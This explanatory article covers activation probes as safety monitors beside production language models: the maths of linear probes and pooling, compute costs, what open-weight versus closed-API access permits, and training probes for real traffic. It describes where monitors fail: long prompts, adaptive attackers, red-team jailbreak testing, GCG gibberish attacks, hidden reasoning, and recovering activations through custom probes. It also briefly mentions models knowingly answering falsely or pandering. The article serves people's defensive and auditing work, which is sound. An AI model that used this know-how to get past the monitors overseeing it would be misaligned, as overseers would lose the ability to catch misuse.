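# Activation probes as safety classifiers beside production language models, and the white-box access they need

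## What an activation probe is and where it can be attached

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state, the numbers the model computes as it turns a user's words into an answer. AI companies use probes as safety guards, for instance to flag requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, because the model has already done nearly all of the computing. However, a business that rents a model through an API, an interface that accepts and returns text, normally cannot access the model's internal state.

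### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates each token's vector using the tokens before that token, so "shoot" ends up with different numbers after a sentence about cameras than after one about rifles. The vectors the layers output are the model's activations. The model uses the last layer's vector for the latest token to compute a probability for each possible next token, adds one token to the text and repeats the process.

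A model computes new activations for every text, whereas its weights, the numbers a developer sets during training, stay the same. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with about 27 billion weights that anyone can download, has 62 layers, with a vector of 5,376 numbers per token at each, according to *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025). It therefore produces about 333,000 activation values per token across all layers.

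### The linear probe

The simplest probe is one line of arithmetic:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is an activation vector, w is a list of probe weights of the same length, and b is the bias, a single number. w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts z = w·h + b into a score between 0 and 1.

To train the probe, a developer runs labelled examples through the language model, records the activations, and adjusts w and b until harmful examples score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. The language model's weights stay fixed, so attaching the probe doesn't change its answers unless someone acts on the score. A probe on a single layer of Gemma 3 27B has 5,377 numbers to fit. Alain and Bengio (2016) pointed out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that fitting a linear probe in the usual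 way is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than those close to it but not the best overall.

The deployer then picks a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup for Google's model in which a score above the threshold can trigger a safety measure in place of the normal answer.

In this invented example, each activation has three numbers. Let w = (2, −1, 1), b = −1 and the threshold be 0.5. For an exchange with h = (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), w·h = 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 3. Adding b gives 2, and sigmoid(2) is about 0.88, which is above the threshold, so the probe flags the exchange. The table shows the same calculation for six exchanges whose true labels are known.

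| Exchange | True label | h | w·h + b | Score | Flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | 0.88 | yes |
| B | harmful | (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) | −0.2 | 0.45 | no |
| C | harmless | (0.8, 0.2, 0.0) | 0.4 | 0.60 | yes |
| D | harmless | (0.2, 0.6, 0.4) | −0.8 | 0.31 | no |
| E | harmless | (0.1, 1.0, 0.4) | −1.4 | 0.20 | no |
| F | harmless | (0.0, 1.5, 0.5) | −2.0 | 0.12 | no |

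The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the probe flags. It flags one of the four, C, so the rate is 25%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful exchanges that the probe misses. It misses one of the two, B, so the rate is 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 catches B without changing the false positive rate. Raising it to 0.7 stops the probe from flagging C, but the probe still misses B. No threshold gets all six right, and only a better probe could, because this one scores C, which is harmless, higher than B, which is harmful.

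A false positive rate of 25% would make a product unusable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set their experimental classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in a reference set of chats. Even at that rate, a classifier would wrongly refuse a thousand of every million harmless conversations.

Real exchanges also run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, each with its own vector, and a probe has to combine these vectors into one classification. The simplest way is to average them, but a short harmful passage can have little effect on the average of a long document, so more elaborate designs exist.

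### What a text classifier does, and what it costs

The usual alternative to a probe is a text classifier, a separate model that takes the text of an exchange and returns a verdict. Some developers fine-tune a model for this, continuing its training on labelled examples. Anthropic did so in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), with one classifier for user messages and another for the model's answers. Others prompt a general-purpose language model with a description of what to look for, followed by the exchange, and parse the reply.

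A text classifier has the practical advantage of working on text from any source. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) contrasts text monitors, which are easier to reuse across models, with activation monitors, which depend on how one version of one model arranges its internal numbers. If the developer changes the model, the old w may no longer fit.

That independence requires a second round of computation, because a text classifier has to process every token through all of its own layers. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the guarded model. Kramár and colleagues note that a classifier as capable as the model it watches could double the total compute.

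A probe on the served model, the one that produces the answers users get, skips this step. The served model already computes its activations to answer, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each number in h. Cunningham and colleagues calculate this added work for a probe that uses every layer of Gemma 3 27B at once. They state that the model has 46 layers with vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. They compare this with a small text classifier with 4 billion weights, which needs about 8 billion operations per token at roughly two per weight.

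The dimensions in that calculation are wrong. Ji's printout lists 62 layers and a width of 5,376, as does a configuration for the model posted on Hugging Face. With these dimensions, the probe needs about 667,000 operations per token, not 377,000. The text classifier therefore needs about 12,000 times as much computation as the probe, rather than the roughly 21,000 times implied by the published figures. The error doesn't affect the argument, because the probe's share of the total computation is negligible either way.

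The calculation counts only the operations the probe adds. It assumes that Gemma 3 27B has already processed the text and that its activations are accessible. Otherwise, most of the saving disappears. The comparison also doesn't cover accuracy, which a developer has to measure separately.

### From diagnostic tool to production guard

Probes began as a way to look inside image classifiers. Alain and Bengio compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network that take readings without disturbing it. In one experiment, they attached probes along ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and used each probe to predict the category. The probe nearest the input got 99% of validation images wrong. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% at the last point they measured.

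That result is possible because the layers put existing information into a form that a simple classifier can use. Each layer can only work with what the previous layer passes on, so it cannot add information about the original input. Alain and Bengio cite a standard theorem for this, the data processing inequality. They compare a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of the same file. Only the picture would help a person facing the lion, although the bytes contain at least as much information.

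The model's full input and weights determine everything in the activations that a safety probe reads. The probe can be tiny because the large model has already done the hard part of interpreting the input.

Alain and Bengio also noted that a probe can be trained on labels other than those the network was trained to predict, and later researchers did this with language models. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one line of this work. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden activations to predict whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes failed on changes as simple as negating a sentence. The probes were suspected of having learned something that only correlated with truth in the training examples. Safety probes may have the same problem. For example, a probe that has learned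 to recognise the vocabulary of virology will flag messages from many virologists.

Using probes to guard products, rather than only for laboratory measurement, depended on how they compared with text classifiers. *Activation Monitoring* reported that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers and that the two made uncorrelated errors, which is a reason to use both. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic published *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study of prompts seeking help with biological weapons. Its better linear probes performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. The team acknowledged that the tests could not show how a probe would hold up against someone trying to evade it, because the attack prompts came from people who were trying to defeat other defences and didn't know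 about the probes.

Anthropic's later paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, partly filled the gap. Hired testers attacked a system containing a probe for an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability but no jailbreak (a prompting trick that defeats a model's safeguards) that worked on all eight target questions. The system paired the probe with a text classifier, so the result is weaker evidence about a probe alone. Anthropic also ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, as a shadow deployment, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%.

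Google began using probes in production at about the same time. Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyber misuse in versions of Gemini open to users. They also report that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and that their methods did not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt. In February 2026 Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced that Anthropic was releasing Claude Opus 4.6 with new probes for cyber misuse, which measure activations while the model generates a response. Anthropic said then that it might introduce real-time blocking. Booth has since reported, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, that the company uses probes to flag trouble before an answer reaches the user.

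### Three places to put a probe

The Anthropic and Google systems use in-model probes, which are attached to the model that serves users. The probe takes as input the activations the model produces while generating the user's answer, and it can update its score with each new token. This placement requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights or activations, for as long as the probe is running. The company that built the model has that access, and so does anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines.

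The deployer can instead attach the probe to a second model, called a sidecar, which is usually a smaller open-weight model run on the same text as the served model. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a deployment in production where probes on the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B detect personal information in messages to the Japanese technology company's AI agents. Since the sidecar needs only text, the served model can be any model, but the deployer has to run a full pass through the sidecar as well. The activations also show how Llama processes a message, which may differ from how the served model processes it.

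A developer can also use a probe to train a text classifier, then deploy the classifier without the probe. In this process, called distillation, the probe scores a large body of text and the classifier, or student, learns to reproduce the scores. Producing the scores requires white-box access to some model, but the finished student needs only text. Distillation has already worked in the opposite direction. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports an experiment in which a probe was trained on scores from a text classifier. These scores carry more information than plain harmful-or-harmless labels, but the probe did only about as well as one trained on the labels. It remains to be seen whether a student trained on a probe's scores does better than a text classifier trained directly on the labels.

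A closed model is a served model that its deployer can reach only through an API, without access to its weights or activations. The deployer cannot use an in-model probe but can still use a sidecar or a distilled classifier. How much protection is lost probably depends on what the guard has to detect. A request for a nerve agent recipe is the same whichever model processes it, so a good sidecar may recognise it perfectly well. But whether the served model is knowingly giving a false answer is a fact about that model, and another model's activations may contain little information about it.

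## What each level of access permits and what a closed API rules out

The guards a deployer can build depend on what the model's operator lets the deployer see. Someone who runs an open-weight model can read every activation, while a customer of a closed API gets text and perhaps a few probabilities. Each level of access in the table below also allows the guards in the rows beneath it.

| Access | What the deployer can read | Guards this level adds |
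|---|---|---|
| Full weights, run by the deployer | Every activation, output score and token | In-model probe on any layer; stopping an answer on the probe's score |
| Hosted open-weight model, with activations | Whatever internal data the host returns | Probe on that data, for as long as the host offers it |
| Hosted open-weight model, text only | Text, plus weights the deployer can download | Probe on a second copy of the same model |
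| Closed API with log-probabilities | Text and the probabilities of a few likely tokens | Yes/no score; classifier on first-token probabilities |
| Closed API, text only | Text | Text classifier, sidecar probe, distilled classifier |

### Open weights, self-hosted or rented

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) attaches probes to Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model. It compares them with guard models and moderation APIs that need an extra model call, and reports that the probes outperformed several of these in one setting.

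A deployer with the weights can also compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the probe's score. It can use these gradients to search for inputs that fool the probe before an attacker finds them.

Many businesses rent open-weight models from a hosting company instead. If the host returns only text, the customer can still download the same weights and run its own copy on each exchange. Given the same tokens, the copy should produce nearly the same activations as the served model, unless the host has altered or compressed the weights. Running the copy costs as much as running any other sidecar of that size, but it removes most of the doubt about whether one model's activations can show what another is doing.

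A host could also return internal data directly. In December 2024 the interpretability company Goodfire launched Ember, which it described as the first hosted API of this kind, for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ember gave customers features instead of raw activations. Goodfire extracts these features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to represent activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Training penalises poor reconstruction of the original activation and large feature values, and the second penalty pushes most values to zero.

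Customers could build classifiers on these features. In Goodfire's demonstration, a decision tree classified the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy and little tuning, using three features labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". This shows that the method works in principle, but the task was unrelated to safety.

Goodfire has deprecated its SAE demo interface and API, according to a February 2026 note on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, which describes an earlier preview. A customer who had built a guard on such a service would have to rebuild it elsewhere. This is possible with Llama, because anyone can download the weights, but it would not be possible with a closed model.

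### Why log-probabilities do not replace activations

Some closed APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) explains how to get them for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI, which returns them for up to 20 top alternatives at each step. The model computes log-probabilities from its activations, which raises the question of whether a probe could use them.

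To choose a token, the model takes the last layer's activation vector h and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary:

s = U·h

U is a matrix with one row of numbers per token. If u_t is the row for token t, that token's score is u_t·h. The model converts the scores into probabilities, which gives

log P(t) = u_t·h − C

where C is the same for every token. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, point out that C cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

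log P(a) − log P(b) = (u_a − u_b)·h

So the difference between two log-probabilities is a measurement of h in one direction.

If an API returned the whole score vector s, a linear probe could use s about as well as the last layer's activations. A vocabulary normally has many more tokens than h has entries, so there would be more equations than unknowns, and anyone who knew U could usually solve for h. Someone who didn't know U could determine h only up to an invertible linear map A, because replacing h with A·h and U with U·A⁻¹ leaves every score the same. That would be enough for a linear probe, because its weights can compensate for A.

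A top-20 list contains far less information, since it gives only 19 independent differences and h has 5,376 entries in a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B. The other 5,357 dimensions remain almost unconstrained, because the list shows only that the missing tokens scored lower. A probe also needs the same measurements for every exchange, but the listed tokens change from step to step, so the 19 differences measure h along different directions each time.

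The table compares two activations to show what can get lost. It uses the invented probe from the previous section, with w = (2, −1, 1) and b = −1, and an example value of u_yes − u_no = (1, −1, 1).

| h | log P(yes) − log P(no) | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| (−1.5, 0.5, 3.5) | 1.5 | 0.27 |

The probe flags the first exchange and passes the second, but someone who can see only the two log-probabilities cannot tell them apart.

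Even a complete score vector would cover only the last layer, and developers usually place probes in the middle of the model. Chlenski and colleagues describe the model's internal state as a running sum to which each layer adds its output. The final scores depend on the total, after some rescaling, and don't reveal what each layer added. Researchers showed in 2024 that API outputs can leak some of the structure of a production model's final layer, but this doesn't provide the middle-layer activations for each exchange.

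Log-probabilities can still support a useful guard. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tests LADE, which classifies a query from the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. With the full distribution, LADE caught 93.92% of harmful queries and wrongly flagged 2.33% of harmless ones on three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. With only the probabilities of the top five tokens, it caught 93.60% and wrongly flagged 2.51%.

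*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for a different monitor, which tracks the scores a model gives to fixed lists of refusal and compliance words as it writes. Only 2–3% of the refusal words appeared among the top 20 tokens, and the paper concludes that ordinary top-k lists are not enough. Extending the list to 200 tokens hardly helped with GCG, an attack that adds machine-optimised gibberish to a prompt.

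The two results are compatible. LADE draws on 500 informative tokens, and about three of them, not counting refusal words, typically appear in the top five. The other monitor needs particular words, which are usually missing. A method that can use whichever tokens appear is therefore a better choice for a deployer limited to top-k lists. Both papers simulated this limit on models whose full output was available, so the figures may not carry over to a large closed model.

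### Which closed models return log-probabilities

The availability of log-probabilities varies by model and can change with little warning. Chlenski and colleagues collected them from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but left out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which they say don't provide them to users.

That claim seems too strong for GPT-5. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report getting some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. One user found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and 5.4 gave a server error if asked for more than one. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

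The requests that users posted in full had reasoning switched off. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and according to an OpenAI error message quoted in the thread, they do not support log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's page on GPT-6 Astra, reasoning can be switched off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the same restriction on log-probabilities applies to the GPT-6 family, a guard that needs them could not use the company's flagship. A deployer should test the exact model and settings it will use, and decide in advance what the guard does if the API stops returning log-probabilities.

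### Asking the model a yes/no question

The closest substitute for a probe on a closed API is to ask a model about the exchange and read the probability of its answer. The deployer sends the exchange with a question such as "Does this conversation give practical help with making a weapon? Answer yes or no." It requests log-probabilities for the first token of the reply and computes

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

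*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses this formula with the labels U for unsafe and S for safe, after checking that each label was a single token in every model tested. If a label were split into several tokens, the probability of the first token would not be the probability of the label. A deployer should also check for variants such as "Yes" and "yes" and add their probabilities.

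Suppose log P(yes) is −2.5 and log P(no) is −0.1. The probabilities are about 0.08 and 0.90, and the score is about 0.08. A deployer who parsed the text would see "no" and pass the exchange. With the score, the deployer can set the threshold at 0.05 and flag it. The lower threshold is useful when a missed attack does much more harm than a false alarm. Dong suggests a related use, in which an application sends a case to a person when the top two answers have similar log-probabilities.

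Dividing the formula through by P(yes) shows that the score equals sigmoid(log P(yes) − log P(no)), which is sigmoid((u_yes − u_no)·h). The score is therefore the output of a linear probe on the last layer, with weights that the model's developer fixed during training. The deployer cannot fit those weights to labelled examples and can only reword the question, rescale the score and move the threshold.

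Unlike an in-model probe, the yes/no question needs a second call that processes the whole exchange, which removes most of the compute savings. The score also depends on an activation from when the model judges the finished transcript, which may differ from its activations while writing the answer. If the model gave a false answer despite encoding the correct one, its reply to the yes/no question might not reveal this.

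Sometimes the API's list of top tokens omits one that the guard needs. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reads yes/no log-probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 120 selected examples, using three versions of the prompt. With two versions, both answers always appeared in the list. With the third, the team dropped five GPT-4o mini results because "yes" or "no" was missing. A guard needs a rule for this case, such as assigning the missing answer the probability of the last token on the list, which is an upper limit on its true value.

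With a text-only API, a deployer can still approximate the score by asking the question repeatedly and counting the answers, if the API allows random sampling. This is expensive, because even 100 calls give an estimate with a standard error of 3 percentage points if the true probability of "yes" is 10%. For most traffic, a dedicated text classifier or a sidecar would make more sense.

### What a closed API rules out

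A closed API mainly rules out running a probe on the served model's own layers. This matters most when the safety classifier is meant to detect something about the model itself.

A deployer on a closed API also cannot stop an answer based on an internal signal. An operator with white-box access can score each token's activations and halt the model before it produces the next token. An API customer can stream the answer, run a text classifier or sidecar on the part that has arrived, and close the connection if the guard flags it. But the guard can only catch a problem once the text contains enough evidence, and by then the user may have seen some of it, unless the application delays the text for everyone.

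Another problem is that a closed API can hide the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide covering models up to GPT-5.5, says the API does not show the raw reasoning tokens. Customers can request a summary and can receive the reasoning in encrypted form to send back with later requests. They also pay for these tokens at the output rate. The guide says a model may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them for one response.

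One example in the guide has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. A text classifier or sidecar checking that response could read only the other 162 tokens, about 14% of what the model wrote. The missing reasoning may not matter for a simple harmful request, because the final answer contains the dangerous part. For an agent that takes actions, the reasoning might be the only written evidence of why it chose them. The summary may help, but it can leave out the detail a guard needs.

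Open weights remove this restriction. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the open-weight gpt-oss models write their reasoning to a separate "analysis" channel. Whoever runs the model can pass that channel to a text classifier and probe the activations that produce it.

### What a provider could offer

A provider could remove much of the constraint without releasing its weights by running a probe and acting on the result itself, as Anthropic and Google do. The customer then gets some protection but doesn't choose what the probe detects or its threshold.

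A provider could also return a score with each answer and let the customer decide how to act on it. OpenAI has done this with a separate moderation model since June 4, 2026, according to its *Changelog*. OpenAI's *Moderation* explains that a customer can add a setting to a generation request to receive scores for both the input and the output in 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and instructions for illicit acts.

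These scores have the practical limits of an outside text classifier. When a customer streams an answer, the scores arrive only after the model has finished, so the customer cannot use them to stop the output midway. A refusal that discusses harmful content can trigger a flag. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the moderation model and warns that customers who rely on particular scores may have to recalibrate. The categories are fixed, so a bank that wanted to detect attempts to extract account data would need another guard.

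In the most flexible arrangement, the provider would host a customer's probe. The customer would supply labelled examples, and the provider would train the probe on its own machines and return one score per exchange. The extra computing would be negligible. Ember offered something similar for open-weight models, but neither it nor OpenAI's moderation service runs a customer's probe on a closed model.

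A provider would have to restrict such a service. If a customer could choose the probe weights w freely, they could submit a probe with a 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, and read off the first entry of h. With 5,376 such probes, they could recover the entire activation vector of a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B. The provider could prevent this by training the probes itself, limiting their number, or returning only a flag. These measures would make the service less flexible, though a deployer who wants to detect one kind of misuse may not mind.

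### Access for outside auditors

An auditor checking a company's model, or the probe that guards it, faces the same limits as an API customer. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more access. As far as was publicly known when they wrote, outside audits of leading proprietary models had relied mostly on queries and outputs.

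They argue that gradients let an auditor search much more efficiently than by trial and error for inputs that make a system fail. Some of the most effective attacks on closed models had come from using gradients to find such inputs for an open model, then trying them on the closed one. Fine-tuning can also reveal harmful abilities that a developer's safety training has suppressed but not removed.

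Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. By querying the model, the auditor can collect examples of good behaviour, but untested prompts might still produce pandering. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics.

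This is a good argument, but a failed probe doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, which could be in a form that a linear probe cannot read or at a layer the auditor didn't try. A successful probe isn't conclusive either, because a model can represent a user's politics without acting on them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability methods are imperfect.

Black-box access doesn't let an auditor study input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. If a request fails, the auditor may not know whether the model refused it or a probe blocked it. A fragile model behind an effective probe might therefore look the same from outside as a robust model behind a probe that adds little.

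Casper and colleagues argue that auditors don't need to take a model's weights away, in response to the usual concerns that wider access could expose trade secrets and that a leaked model could be misused. A developer could let auditors run analyses through a special API, which the paper calls de facto white-box access. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one, or work on site under confidentiality agreements. The paper compares on-site work to nuclear facility inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors.

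The API option is the least settled of these. Casper and colleagues note that some internal data could let an outsider reconstruct a model's weights even if the weights never leave the company. They say that how to design an interface that is both flexible and secure is an open research problem.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more weight to the advantages of black-box audits. They work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks, and test the system as it would behave in practice. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and discusses when stronger access is necessary. Queries may be enough to audit a text filter. An auditor would need a probe's scores, and preferably the activations, to check whether the probe works for the reasons its provider claims.

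An auditor can work on site at a company and still have access to the model only through a chat window. To test a probe properly, auditors would need terms that let them read activations or run their own code on the model.

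## Training a probe that holds up on production traffic

Anyone who can read a model's activations can fit a probe to labelled examples. Training one that still works on real traffic is harder, because real traffic differs from the training examples in length, topic and the tricks people use. This difference is called a distribution shift. The developer starts with a written policy and a set of labelled exchanges, then records activations, chooses layers, decides how to combine the token scores, trains several versions of the probe and tests them on data unlike the training data.

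### Policy and examples

The policy describes what the probe should flag and what it should let through. For their probes against biological weapons, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a "constitution" that outlined permitted and restricted content. For example, it restricted teaching the model a new cipher, presumably because an attacker could use the cipher to disguise later requests.

The team used Claude models and this constitution to generate about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. To make the probes harder for attackers to evade, the team also translated prompts, encoded them in ciphers and put them into jailbreak templates.

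A probe may need far fewer examples. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers trained their probe on about a quarter of their dataset and found that more examples didn't help. Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on 3,175 examples, made up of 1,928 short cyberattack requests, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks (conversations that start innocently and become malicious over several turns).

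The harmless examples should include some that look like attacks. Otherwise, the probe can do well in training by flagging a whole topic. Google's security experts collected harmless requests, such as to explain how hackers broke into Equifax in 2017 or to review code for vulnerabilities. The team also generated harmless conversations about security that resemble the start of a multi-turn attack. The published breakdown of the training data doesn't list these cases separately, so it's unclear how many were used to train the probes.

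Testing also needs hard cases. When the Anthropic team set a probe and two text classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a general set of chats, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. A low false positive rate on general traffic can hide a high rate on requests from biologists or security engineers, so a deployer should measure the rate separately for these groups.

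The developer splits the examples into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings such as the threshold, and a test set for measuring the finished probe. The same request must not appear in more than one set, even in a different form. Kramár and colleagues made long test prompts by inserting short harmful requests into large amounts of code. They found that 1,711 of the 2,147 prompts contained requests that matched the training data, and removing these left 436.

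### Recording activations

The developer runs each example through the language model and either saves the activations or recomputes them each time they are used in training. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving them to disk, which let the team try many probe designs without rerunning Gemini. The Anthropic team recommends recomputing them, because moving activations in and out of storage took much longer than producing them.

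The two teams probably disagree because Google's probes use one layer and Anthropic's use all of them. In Gemma 3 27B, at two bytes per number, one layer's activations take up about 11 kilobytes per token, and all 62 layers take up about 670 kilobytes. Storing activations for 3,000 prompts averaging 1,000 tokens each would take about 32 gigabytes for one layer and 2 terabytes for all 62.

The production system also has to compute the probe's inputs and scores the same way the training code does. The Anthropic team found that infrastructure bugs could create effective jailbreaks, so a deployer should test the complete system as well as the probe.

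### Which layers to read

Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through Gemini. At OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing tried several evenly spaced layers of a version of GPT-4o in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025), and got the best results about three quarters of the way through. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes also worked well at later layers, except the last one. A developer who wants a single layer can therefore start in the middle and compare a few later ones on the validation set.

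The Anthropic team avoided having to choose a layer by joining the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector. They tested the resulting linear probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of general chats, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Probes that used fewer layers consistently did worse.

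This is good evidence for using all layers if the developer can handle the extra data. But the team cut the test exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the result doesn't show how the probe performs on much longer documents. Kramár and colleagues tested far longer prompts but didn't try an all-layer probe.

### Combining the token scores

Let s_t = w·h_t be the score of token t in an exchange of n tokens. The formulas below combine these scores into one total, S, for the whole exchange. The probe then adds the bias to S and applies the sigmoid.

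**Mean pooling** averages the scores:

S = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

For a linear probe, averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation vector. The developer can therefore train on one vector per exchange, which saves a lot of storage.

**An exponential moving average (EMA)** gives recent tokens more weight:

E_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·E_(t−1), with E_0 = 0

S = the largest E_t

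Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced this design because mean pooling did badly on long inputs. They set α to 0.5, so each token counts half as much as the one after it. They trained the probe with mean pooling and used the moving average only when running it. Their version applies the sigmoid before averaging.

**Attention pooling** learns which tokens to weigh most heavily. In the Google version, a small neural network first converts each activation h_t into a shorter vector y_t. The probe has several "heads", each with two learned vectors: q determines how much a token counts, and v determines how harmful it looks. For one head,

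S = [Σ_t e^(q·y_t) · (v·y_t)] / [Σ_t e^(q·y_t)]

and the probe adds up the results from all heads. This doesn't require going back over old tokens whenever a new one arrives. Each head can keep a running average and a running total of the weights, and update both.

**MultiMax** takes the single highest-scoring token for each head and adds the results:

S = Σ_heads max_t (v·y_t)

**The max of rolling means** applies attention pooling to short windows, and then takes the highest window. For one head and a window of 10 tokens ending at t,

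m_t = [Σ_j e^(q·y_j) · (v·y_j)] / [Σ_j e^(q·y_j)], where j runs from t − 9 to t

S = the largest m_t

Again, the probe adds up the heads. Kramár and colleagues used 10 by default.

An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose every harmless token scores −2, every token in a 20-token harmful passage scores 4, the bias is 0 and the threshold is 0.5. The table gives the final score for the passage alone, for the passage inside a 1,000-token document, and for a harmless 1,000-token document in which one stray token scores 4. For simplicity, the rolling mean weighs all 10 tokens equally.

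| Text | Mean | Maximum | EMA | Rolling mean of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passage alone | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Harmful passage in a long document | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Harmless document, one stray token | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.20 |

In the long document, the mean is (980 × −2 + 20 × 4) / 1,000 = −1.88. The sigmoid turns this into 0.13, almost the same as for the harmless document, so the probe misses the attack. The maximum catches the attack but also flags the harmless document because of one token. The moving average with α = 0.5 wrongly flags that document too. Only the rolling mean gets all three right, because a harmful passage fills its window but a stray token doesn't.

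Attention pooling can fail in the same way as the mean if the document is long enough. Suppose the probe learns to give each harmful token 50 times the weight of a harmless one. In the 1,000-token document, the weighted average is about 1.0 and the score is 0.74, so the probe flags it. In a document of 100,000 tokens, the harmless tokens outweigh the passage by about 100 to 1, and the score falls to 0.13.

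### Judging an answer while the model writes it

A classifier that can stop an answer midway has to make a decision at every token. The Anthropic team changed the training to deal with two problems this creates.

One problem is that an answer of 1,000 tokens gives the probe 1,000 chances to raise a false alarm. The team therefore trained the probe on a sliding mean. If z_t = w·h_t + b is the score at token t before the sigmoid, the smoothed score is

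z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Averaging the probe's scores over a window of tokens limits the effect of a single odd token, so the probe flags an answer only if the evidence persists. A window of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. In use, the probe replaces the window with an exponential moving average, because this requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

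The other problem is that labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two answers begin with the same 200 tokens of harmless chemistry, then one gives instructions for a nerve agent and the other doesn't. Ordinary training treats the opening as harmful in one example and harmless in the other, and pushes its score towards 0.5. The probe should instead give the opening a low score and raise the score only when the instructions begin.

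The team solved this by weighting the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = Σ_t w_t · BCE(y, sigmoid(z̄_t))

w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_j e^(z̄_j/τ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. The setting τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on high scores, and the team used τ = 1.

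If the smoothed score is −3 for the 200-token opening and 3 for the 50 tokens of instructions that follow, each token of the instructions has e^6, or about 400, times the weight of a token of the opening. The whole opening has about 1% of the total weight, so classifying it as harmless adds almost nothing to the training loss.

The weighting has the opposite effect on a harmless exchange. If the probe wrongly gives any part a high score, that part gets most of the weight and training penalises the error heavily. This matches how the guard is used, where one false alarm ends the answer.

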